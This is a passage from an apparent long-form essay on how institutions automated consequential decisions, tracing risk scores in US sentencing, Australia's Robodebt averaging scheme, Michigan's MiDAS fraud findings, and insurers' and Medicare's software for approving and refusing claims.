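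The commission based this grid mainly on the sentences judges had typically been giving, and it is not a risk score. Yet it bound federal judges far more tightly than risk scores ever have, until the US Supreme Court made it advisory in 2005. American courts therefore came closest to sentencing by formula through a public reform that Congress had voted for.

Harcourt himself attributes the whole sequence to a lasting desire to predict crime, which a shortage of money held back in the early years. That desire would be a common cause of both the parole tables and the sentencing grids.

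The move from parole to sentencing also probably did not raise the stakes much. When judges set only a wide range, the parole board largely determined how long someone stayed in prison. Risk scores at sentencing affect the same prison time, but the decision is made earlier and by a judge.

### How COMPAS reached the courtroom

A better example of a tool moving beyond its purpose is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), commercial software from Northpointe, now called equivant. Corrections departments used it to plan offenders' treatment and supervision. *36. Sentencing*, a collection of case notes for Wisconsin defence lawyers, points out that its developer, Tim Brennan, has said he did not design it for sentencing. Brennan had wanted to keep COMPAS out of the courts, but he gradually became less opposed because so many important decisions are made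 there.

*Punishing Risk* (Collins, 2018) calls sentencing an "off-label" use of risk-scoring tools, like prescribing a drug for a condition it was not approved to treat. The tools' creators warn that they did not design them to help decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. But the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, endorsed roughly that use when it revised its model sentencing code.

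In Wisconsin, the step to sentencing was small and administrative. The corrections department already used COMPAS and also prepared the presentence reports that tell judges about a defendant, so it put the scores in those reports. Judges did not have to buy or approve anything. The tool had already been paid for through its earlier use, like the cameras in Volokh's example.

### What the court allowed in *Loomis*

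Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. According to Cane, the judge in *State v. Loomis* used the high COMPAS risk scores in Loomis's presentence report as one factor in giving him the maximum sentence with no probation. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret, so he could not check how his score was calculated. He also objected that the score reflected how groups of people behave, when the law entitled him to an individual sentence.

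An expert witness told the trial court that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about prison and could greatly overestimate a person's risk. The judge replied that the score only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges could use risk scores. A judge may consider a score when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, setting the terms of probation, or assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also cannot be the deciding factor on community supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

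The opinion called risk assessment a "poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence, according to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* in Today's General Counsel. It also required presentence reports to warn judges that the formula is secret, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin offenders, and that some studies had questioned whether it rates too many Black offenders as high-risk.

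These limits are hard to enforce. Deciding that someone cannot live safely in the community is very close to deciding to send them to prison. A judge can also nearly always find an independent reason for the sentence in the offence or the criminal record, and the judge in this case had said that the score made no difference. The vendor, equivant, did not seem worried, and its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* announced that the state could "continue to use COMPAS" to help judges with sentencing.

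*Loomis* was a serious public test of extending risk scores to sentencing, but judges were already using them that way. A ruling against the scores would have cast doubt on existing sentences, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court began its opinion by citing a 2007 resolution in which state chief justices endorsed sentencing practices meant to reduce reoffending.

### What judges did with the scores

A rule about how judges may use a risk score matters less if judges mostly ignore the score. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argued that the effects of risk assessment tools "depend crucially on how judges use them", and compared Kentucky with Virginia.

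Kentucky judges had access to risk scores in bail cases before June 2011. A new law then required them to consider the scores, which now came with recommendations. Megan Stevenson, a law professor and economist, studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, as The Intercept (2020) reported. By the start of 2016, more than half the increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

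The economist Alex Albright studied the same reform and found that judges were more likely to reject a recommendation of release for Black defendants with a moderate score than for similar white defendants. In Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, Stevenson interprets this to mean that judges read "moderate" as low risk when the defendant was white and as a warning when the defendant was Black.

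In later work, Albright used the 2011 change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction, since judges saw predictions both before and after it, and found that the recommendations had an effect of their own. Adding a suggested decision to a score that an institution already uses can give the system considerably more influence, even if the institution thinks of it as a change in presentation.

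Virginia was the first state to build risk scores into its sentencing guidelines so that low-risk drug and property offenders could avoid prison, according to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*. Courts there began using the scores statewide in the early 2000s. The guidelines recommended diverting nonviolent offenders from jail or prison if they scored below a cutoff.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cutoff with offenders just above it. The two groups were much alike, so a sudden difference in their sentences was probably due to the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the scores influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion got it, and judges appeared to use the scores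 less over time.

To find the overall effect, the two economists compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Judges seem to have departed from the scores' recommendations largely because they had aims the scores did not measure. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points compared with older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall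 but lengthened sentences for the young.

Racial disparities did not clearly change statewide, but they grew in the courts that relied most on the scores. This was partly because judges there were more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score.

### Why overrides matter

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed risk scores less closely as they got used to them. If they were gradually surrendering their authority, one would expect the opposite. This is fairly strong evidence, from real cases involving prison terms, against the idea that people defer to a machine simply because it has been around for a while. Laboratory work on automation bias, in which people follow a machine despite contrary evidence, has to be read alongside these findings.

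I would not stretch this to cover every institution, though.

Judges have high status and legal discretion, and a defence lawyer is usually there to challenge the score. A clerk who confirms draft decisions on parking appeals has none of these. Judges can also override a score without checking its accuracy. The Virginia judges' disagreements with the scores seem to have been mostly about whether youth deserves leniency, which would not help them notice a wrong entry in someone's criminal record.

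Judges may also have used low scores to make leniency politically safer. Virginia's tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences for this group fell overall after its introduction. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. If judges did use the scores this way, the machine had real authority, but they relied on it when it suited them.

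### Where the scores are now

Risk scores remain widespread. Stevenson and Cox describe judges and officials using them in bail, sentencing, parole, probation conditions and prison placement. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) lists Alabama, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Hawaii and Illinois among the states with some form of risk assessment at sentencing. In Illinois, scores have returned at sentencing decades after the state gave up parole release. Researchers also still study risk scores in pretrial hearings, as in Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025).

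Some attempts to expand the use of risk scores have failed. California's legislature voted in 2018 to replace cash bail with a system built on risk assessment, but about 56% of voters rejected the law in a 2020 referendum before it could take effect. The bail industry opposed it for commercial reasons, and some civil rights groups did so because they distrusted the algorithms. Earlier in 2020, the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted pretrial scores, withdrew its support over racial inequity. The vote blocked a statewide mandate, but counties could still use scores locally.

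### How far the case fits

Institutions first delegated a forecast, and it informed decisions with higher stakes than a parking fine. Officials used Burgess's table to help decide whether men stayed in prison, and COMPAS affected how closely officials supervised people. The case can therefore show a tool spreading within criminal justice, but not a habit that began with small disputes.

Risk scores spread from parole and treatment to new kinds of decisions, including sentencing, but people kept the final say. There is good evidence that the earlier use of COMPAS led to its use in sentencing, because the department already using the software added its output to reports that judges already read. The link from Burgess to modern sentencing is much weaker, given three decades of slow adoption, the collapse of confidence in parole and a general wish to predict crime.

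Whether anyone examined the step beforehand varied by state. Virginia ran a pilot before taking its tool statewide, but in Wisconsin the main legal test came after the scores were already in use. *Loomis* set formal limits on the scores, and California's voters refused to mandate them. In Kentucky and Virginia, the most effective restraint was that judges could disregard the recommendations and often did, though this will last only as long as the law allows it.

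## Welfare debts, from computer matching to automatic demands

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia could ignore a risk score. Australian welfare officers once had an even bigger role, because they had to investigate a computer's finding before it could have any effect. From 2015 the government removed that investigation from its search for overpaid benefits. The resulting scheme, known as Robodebt, made unlawful demands on about 433,000 people before it ended in 2019.

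Officials were still looking for people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits, and they used much the same records. The change was in how much a human had to check before the government demanded money.

### The officer behind the match

In August 1990, an Australian minister announced a data-matching programme and presented it as fair to the taxpayers who funded benefits, according to a passage of the later official inquiry quoted by WSWS (2023). Computers compared what people on benefits had declared with the records of other agencies, such as the tax office. A mismatch proved little by itself, because benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, but an employer's return to the tax office might give only a total for the year.

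An officer from the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, therefore had to investigate. They read the file, asked the recipient about the discrepancy and, if that did not settle it, required the employer to supply pay details. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. These figures come from the Robodebt Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

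Officers sometimes used income averaging, dividing a person's income over a long period equally among its fortnights. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces this practice back more than 30 years too, but as a last resort when a full investigation had failed to find the fortnightly figures. The Royal Commission said that officers averaged "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", as quoted in LSJ, a lawyers' magazine. Averaging apparently caused few errors and few complaints, if any.

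### How averaging creates a false debt

Under Robodebt, the tax office's figure became the starting point, and the recipient had to disprove it. The system sent a notice asking the person to explain the discrepancy online. If the person did not reply or could not explain it, the software averaged the income over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and raised a debt for the difference, in many cases with a 10% penalty. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, said this changed how the department found facts and the quality of information it would act on.

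Suppose a woman works in a warehouse from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She earns $1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $15,600 (all sums in Australian dollars). When the job ends, she claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the next 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight.

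Her employer has reported only her total earnings for the year, $15,600, to the tax office. The software divides this by 26 and assigns her an income of $600 for every fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,200 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $600 | $600 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | $250 |
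| Supposed overpayment | none | $250 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to $3,250. The penalty adds $325, so the government demands $3,575 from someone who owes nothing. The averaging also understates her earnings from July to December, but that doesn't help her because she was not claiming then.

She could disprove the debt with payslips if she still had them, but the department's website had advised people to keep them for only six months, and the reviews went back about five years. She might also log on and confirm the correct annual total, without any warning that the software would use her answer to create the debt.

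Human involvement alone would not have protected her. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when people did not respond. Staff who followed the averaging rule would reach the same wrong answer as the software. The older system was safer because officers looked for the missing facts.

### How the proposal got past the lawyers

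Staff in Human Services began working on the idea in early 2014 and asked why they needed to verify data from a trusted source before acting on it. Computer matching had flagged 260,000 people for the 2013–14 tax year, but the department could review only about 30,000 of them. It also had 866,857 matches from the three previous years that nobody had followed up.

The department's own tests gave some warning. When staff applied averaging to cases from 2010–11, it produced an overpayment in 94% of them. Another analysis found that averaging increased the debts by 13%.

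A separate Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law. In November 2014 its policy staff wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation", because the law assessed earnings by the fortnight. They added that the department could not let any debt calculated this way reach a tribunal. In December a departmental lawyer advised that such a debt might not be consistent with the law. Social Services sent its objections to Human Services in January 2015.

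A briefing to ministers the next month did mention that the law would need to change. But by early March, the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it said officials would assess income the same way as before. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by telling Social Services that the scheme would not use averaging when he intended it to. The Royal Commission concluded that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, but the anti-corruption commission accepted that he had relied on his officials and cleared him of corruption.

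Officials noticed this change, thought it was probably unlawful and said so in writing, so it was not the imperceptible change described in the literature on function creep. Cabinet did not examine the change because the paper it received left out the part that most needed scrutiny.

### Twenty thousand notices a week

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. Officials could therefore have expected that most people would end up with averaged debts simply because they had moved, missed the message or misunderstood it. The full online system still started in September 2016, without a proper evaluation of the pilots. The department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, the same number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

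By late January 2017, 99,404 people had received debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system. According to the Royal Commission's overview, the department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to make people respond online. Some people first learned of a debt from a debt collector. That summer, news outlets reported the suicide of a young man.

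The acting Ombudsman investigated and found that the system had "shifted complex fact finding and data entry functions from the department to the individual", as The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) reported. But he also concluded that the data matching worked well and that the system could calculate debts accurately, according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading him.

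Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Most of the reviews were still to come, with 681,292 from early 2017 onwards, according to a footnote in the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission.

### Why small debts took so long to test in court

The government asserted at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts, according to the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. That averages roughly $4,070 for each of about 433,000 people. An official could see a debt of that size as a routine correction, open to appeal, but for the woman in the example it would be about eight fortnights of benefit.

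The small size of each debt also protected the scheme. Few people will hire a lawyer over $4,000, and many could not work out how the department had reached the figure. Some appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which set aside a number of debts because averaging could not prove that someone had been overpaid. Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but went on averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to hear about them.

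In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the government draft advice that averaging was unlawful. Officials neither had it finalised nor acted on it. When a recipient named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling that could affect all the other debts.

Her case did prompt the department to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income. A second case, *Amato*, ended with a court declaring much the same. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged data alone.

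The individual right of appeal had existed throughout. It corrected some errors, but each success left the rule that caused them in place.

### What the government paid and changed

In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 381,000 people, who had paid about $750 million in total, and to cancel the unpaid debts. It also settled a class action for about $112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, which claimants used to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

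Beach approved a second settlement in June 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. People who had repaid any part of an averaged debt can generally take a fixed $1,750. Those who had repaid nothing, or no more than they actually owed, can take $1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Beach noted many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the settlement covers people who became mentally ill after losing someone close to them in this way.

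About 125,000 people had registered by then, and the scheme had cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The budget package that included the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. The Department of Social Services said in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* that compensation payments should begin before the end of 2026.

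The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law, and include any legal advice on that question when they go to Cabinet. Both recommendations directly address what went wrong in March 2015. According to the anti-corruption body, the government had implemented both by February 2026.

The report's recommendations on automation were softer, and called only for the government to consider introducing a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published business rules and a clear route to review, and creating a body with the power to audit them. Such a body could have questioned the averaging rule itself, which people appealing against individual debts found very hard to do. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

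### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had already removed human review from a harsher decision, whether someone had obtained benefits by fraud. In October 2013 it began making these decisions with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the system cost $47 million and also searched six years of old claims.

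People who later sued said the software looked for differences between their reports and their employers', sometimes after spreading a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. It sent them questions through online accounts that many no longer used, and could treat a failure to answer as grounds for a fraud finding. This resembles Robodebt, but fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records can't establish whether someone lied or made a mistake.

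State law allowed the agency to demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the overpayment. The agency took money from wages and tax refunds. Bridge Magazine interviewed people who had lost part of their pay, including a man who had kept a record of every sum the state took. One woman had declared bankruptcy.

The software had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015, and the state reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That review covered findings that no person had checked, so the rate does not apply to everything the agency did. A fuller review in 2017 covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. The state reversed 85% of the accusations, which led to $20.8 million in refunds, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

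In 2017, the state settled a suit by the auto workers' union and others. Another group had sued in 2015, and the state argued for years that its members could not claim damages. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million, though Michigan Public (2022) noted that not everyone the state had wrongly accused would qualify. A judge gave the settlement final approval fifteen months later, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

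Michigan kept the software and brought back people to check its findings. Between 2020 and late 2022 the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed nearly all of them after a manual review, according to an audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential. Delays continued even with human review, and in December 2022 the agency still had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them.

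### Trust in the old system or pressure to save

The desire to save money explains a lot about Robodebt. The draft briefing of January 2015 estimated that the scheme would save $1.2 billion gross, more than enough to pay for every other proposal in the briefing. The government elected in 2013 had made debt reduction a priority. The anti-corruption body found that a deputy secretary at Human Services had put unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver the scheme. Jason Ryman, a director who helped develop it, shared a colleague's reservations but felt he had too little time to stop, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

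Michigan also fits this explanation. Its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state cut spending by $3 billion between 2009 and 2011, according to the University of Michigan (2024). Two agencies on opposite sides of the world removed human review within a few years of each other while their governments were trying to save money, a pattern that a common cause would produce. The comparison is imperfect, though, because American states had also been matching wage records by computer for years.

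But the savings targets don't explain why Australian officials chose this way to save. The earlier matching was a large part of the reason. It had left Human Services with 866,857 unexamined leads, each of which looked like money the agency could collect. Computers could find discrepancies at almost no cost, but an officer had to spend time resolving each one, so partial automation had itself created much of the backlog that full automation was supposed to clear.

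Officials also used the old practice to defend the proposal. When Social Services objected in January 2015, Ryman's draft reply said that officers already averaged income when an employer could not supply the details, so the proposal was consistent with existing policy. One of his colleagues later testified that the department's lawyers had seen inaccurate debts as an existing risk, controlled by reviews and appeals. This reasoning credited averaging itself with a safety record that came from how officers had used it, which was rarely and only after an investigation.

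There is less evidence that long experience had made people trust the machine. Staff at Social Services had known about the matching for just as long, and one told the anti-corruption body that the proposal had made him want to swear. If everyone at Human Services had been confident about averaging, there would have been little reason to leave it out of the Cabinet paper. Morrison did testify that he had been told the proposed averaging was an established practice, but the Royal Commission rejected his testimony as untrue, in a passage that the minister Bill Shorten read out.

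The familiarity of computer matching helped the government more once the scheme was under attack. In 2017 ministers insisted that the system had not changed, and the Ombudsman's praise for the matching made that claim easier to believe.

The main motive was probably to save money, and the earlier matching made this way of saving possible and easy to defend. Without a matching programme, a government with the same targets would have had to build one first or look for savings elsewhere.

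## Insurance claims, from sorting to refusal

Insurers first used software to pay claims that were too small or routine to be worth a person's time, whereas the software behind Robodebt and Michigan's fraud findings took money from people. Some American health insurers later used software to refuse claims, or to help their staff refuse them. Since January 2026, Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has had technology companies review certain treatments with the help of AI. These companies earn money only when they turn a treatment down.

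### Why insurers let software pay

Insurers sort claims by how much attention they need, a process they call triage. When a claim arrives, software checks whether the policy was in force, whether it covers this kind of loss, and whether the same bill has come in before. For a health claim, it then checks that the diagnosis code is consistent with the treatment code. If a simple claim passes, the insurer pays it at once, usually up to a limit. The rest go to a claims handler, a nurse or a doctor.

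The ceiling depends on what a review costs. Former executives told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that refusing a health claim could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time. If a review costs $200 and one in ten claims for a $350 blood test is unjustified, reviewing ten claims would cost $2,000 and save $350. The insurer would lose less by paying all ten without review.

Automatic payment is about as safe as automated adjudication gets, because the software's mistakes mostly favour the customer, and the insurer pays for them and so has good reason to look for them. If the software refuses claims, its mistakes cost the customer money, and the customer has to notice them and complain.

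### Damage and fault in motor claims

In motor insurance, software mostly affects how much people get. A driver photographs the damage, and an image-recognition model trained on past claims identifies the damaged parts and predicts whether each needs repair or replacement. The program then adds up the cost of parts and labour. An adjuster may check the total, or the insurer may offer it straight away if it is small. Photographs can't show what is bent behind a bumper, so repairers often find more damage later and ask the insurer for more money.

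To apportion fault, a claims handler answers questions about the road layout, the signals and the point of impact, and the program suggests each driver's share of the blame. The program can do much of this with fixed rules. Insurers in Ontario, for example, must follow a regulation that assigns fault for common types of collision. Under it, a driver who hits the car in front is normally entirely to blame. But if both drivers say their light was green, the result depends on whom the claims handler believes.

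A driver's share of the fault usually reduces what they can recover. Someone with $10,000 of damage who is 20% at fault can claim $8,000 from the other side. In some American states, a driver who is mostly at fault gets nothing.

A driver can challenge their own insurer with a repairer's quotation, a complaint to a regulator or a lawsuit. The other driver in a crash has no contract with that insurer, and may have to sue the driver who caused the crash.

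By 2025 photo estimates were an ordinary part of motor claims, but their accuracy is hard to judge. Insurers and their suppliers rarely publish their figures on how often the final repair bill exceeds the estimate or how often staff change a suggested share of fault. Refusal rates would not reveal low estimates, because a driver who gets one is paid less rather than refused.

### How Cigna made refusals cheap

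In 2010 Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, brought in Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to find savings. It was paying many small claims without examining them, because checking them would have cost more. Muney's team listed tests and treatments along with the diagnoses that justified each one. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors refused those in batches with an electronic signature. Cigna called the system PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis.

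In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal records, that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months.

A doctor signed every refusal, so these decisions were formally machine-assisted. But former employees said the doctors did not see the patients' records, which would make the refusals machine-made in practice.

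In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Until then it had paid for the test without review. Officials estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A conventional review could easily have cost more than that, but PxDx made even small savings worthwhile, and Cigna added the test.

That forecast is unusually good evidence that a system increased refusals, because it was about claims Cigna would otherwise have paid. It doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. Muney said the system identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

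At least one refusal was wrong. Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor, calling it medically unnecessary even though it confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal, so the small sums helped to hide the mistakes, as they did with parking fines and Robodebt.

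Cigna replied that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that the review came after treatment, so nobody was denied care, although patients could still have to pay the bill. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members later sued in California, arguing that the company had not reviewed claims as thoroughly and fairly as state rules require.

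### Refusals of nursing care

Under prior authorization, an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay, so a refusal can leave the patient untreated. The practice is common in Medicare Advantage, the alternative to traditional Medicare in which the government pays private insurers a fixed amount per member. In 2022 these insurers received more than 46 million requests and refused about 7.4% of them, fully or partly. Patients contested fewer than a tenth of the refusals.

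These figures come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations about the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It focuses on post-acute care, which patients receive in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. In traditional Medicare, a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650 on average in 2022 and a month of home visits about $1,907, which suggests how much an insurer can save by sending patients home.

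UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all types of care hardly changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%.

During those years UnitedHealthcare moved this work to naviHealth, which its parent group had bought in 2020. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients and forecasts how much care the patient will need. It appears to have projected 16.6 days for one patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth stopped coverage on the 17th day.

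A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator using nH Predict to determine the best placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not decide on admissions and that the document was wrong if it suggested otherwise.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in 2023. They alleged that it had used nH Predict to override doctors, and that patients won about nine in ten of their appeals. As with parking appeals, that success rate would not mean that nine in ten refusals were wrong. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, ruling that federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge let the contract claims continue. They depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions.

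### Other explanations for the rise

UnitedHealthcare's refusals rose during the same period as automation, but the subcommittee's figures for skilled nursing facilities give several reasons not to attribute the rise to the software alone.

| Requests refused | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
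| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate had nearly tripled by 2020, before it moved the work to naviHealth. Humana had used naviHealth for some post-acute care since 2017, yet its refusal rate was lower in 2022 than in 2019. If nH Predict raised refusals wherever insurers used it, one would expect some sign of that at Humana, although two insurers can use the same tool differently.

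Humana's refusal rate for long-term hospitals, which treat people who are critically ill for a long time, also rose, from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022. The subcommittee's documents do not show whether predictive software played any part. Some of the rise was probably a return to normal, because Humana had relaxed some requirements during the pandemic. But in late 2021 it also held training sessions that stressed how expensive these hospitals were.

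The best evidence against software comes from a test at UnitedHealthcare in 2021. A model sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed staff review. According to the minutes of an internal committee, requests were handled faster and more were refused, which the committee attributed to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That is plausible, since software can be good at finding one relevant line in a long file. But staff may also have been more willing to refuse a request once they knew it had failed an automatic check, and the minutes don't show which explanation is correct.

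All three insurers said that their software could only approve requests and that people made the final medical refusals. That is a safeguard, but the design of an approval system still affects which patients' requests go to a human reviewer. CVS tested a model on past requests at two settings. The setting that approved more requests had a "mistake" rate of 2.1%, compared with 1.5% for the other. A mistake meant approving a request that CVS staff thought should have been refused. The rate did not include cases where the model sent a deserving patient's request to a reviewer who then wrongly refused it.

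The stricter setting saved about $3.6 million on the test cases, while the looser one lost more than $400,000. CVS did not use the model for admissions during the years the subcommittee studied, and later applied it only to skilled nursing facilities.

By late 2022 CVS was automatically approving 76% of its Medicare Advantage requests for surgery and other procedures, but only 11% of requests for facility stays. It estimated that automating approvals of hospital and facility admissions could save at most $13.3 million in staff costs. Refusing such admissions had saved it $2.5 billion. Patients benefit from faster approvals, but an insurer can gain far more from refusals than from automating approvals.

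### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare had required very little prior authorization. In 2023, the requirement applied to less than 1% of spending on Part B, which covers outpatient care and medical supplies, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run through 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose 13 types of service for the first year, including steroid injections in the spine, electrical nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds. The model excludes emergencies and any care that would be dangerous to delay.

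Suppose a doctor in Texas wants to give a patient a spinal injection. The doctor sends the patient's records to the technology company that handles Texas, which checks them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible. Software cannot refuse a request by itself, because a licensed clinician must review every refusal. That clinician works for the technology company, as CMS notes in a fact sheet for doctors.

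After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The doctor can also treat the patient without submitting a request, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains how CMS pays the companies. For each qualifying refusal, CMS takes the average Medicare spending on that service in the region, applies a discount and the company's percentage, and adjusts the result for quality. The percentage can be as high as 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group quoted by Courthouse News.

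If a service usually costs $5,000 and the company's share is 20%, the company earns $1,000 for a refusal, before the discount, and nothing for an approval. CMS says it audits decisions and cuts payments for inaccurate or late ones. But according to records EFF obtained by suing CMS, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, so the company would still get at least $900.

The company earns nothing for a refusal that the patient or doctor gets overturned on appeal, and it can be paid only once per patient for a given service. CMS can also withhold payment or expel a company that performs badly. These rules do more to discourage refusals that someone is likely to contest than those that nobody challenges.

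CMS presents WISeR as protection for patients as well as taxpayers. It cites doctors who billed Medicare for expensive skin substitutes and implants that may not have helped anyone, and it put waste at about 25% of US health spending in its invitation to companies. It also promises to answer most requests within 72 hours. Undark (2026) reported that private insurers had pledged in 2025 to require prior authorization for fewer services, but a CMS spokesperson told KFF Health News that the pledge and WISeR "serve the same goal of protecting patients and Medicare dollars".

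### WISeR's first months

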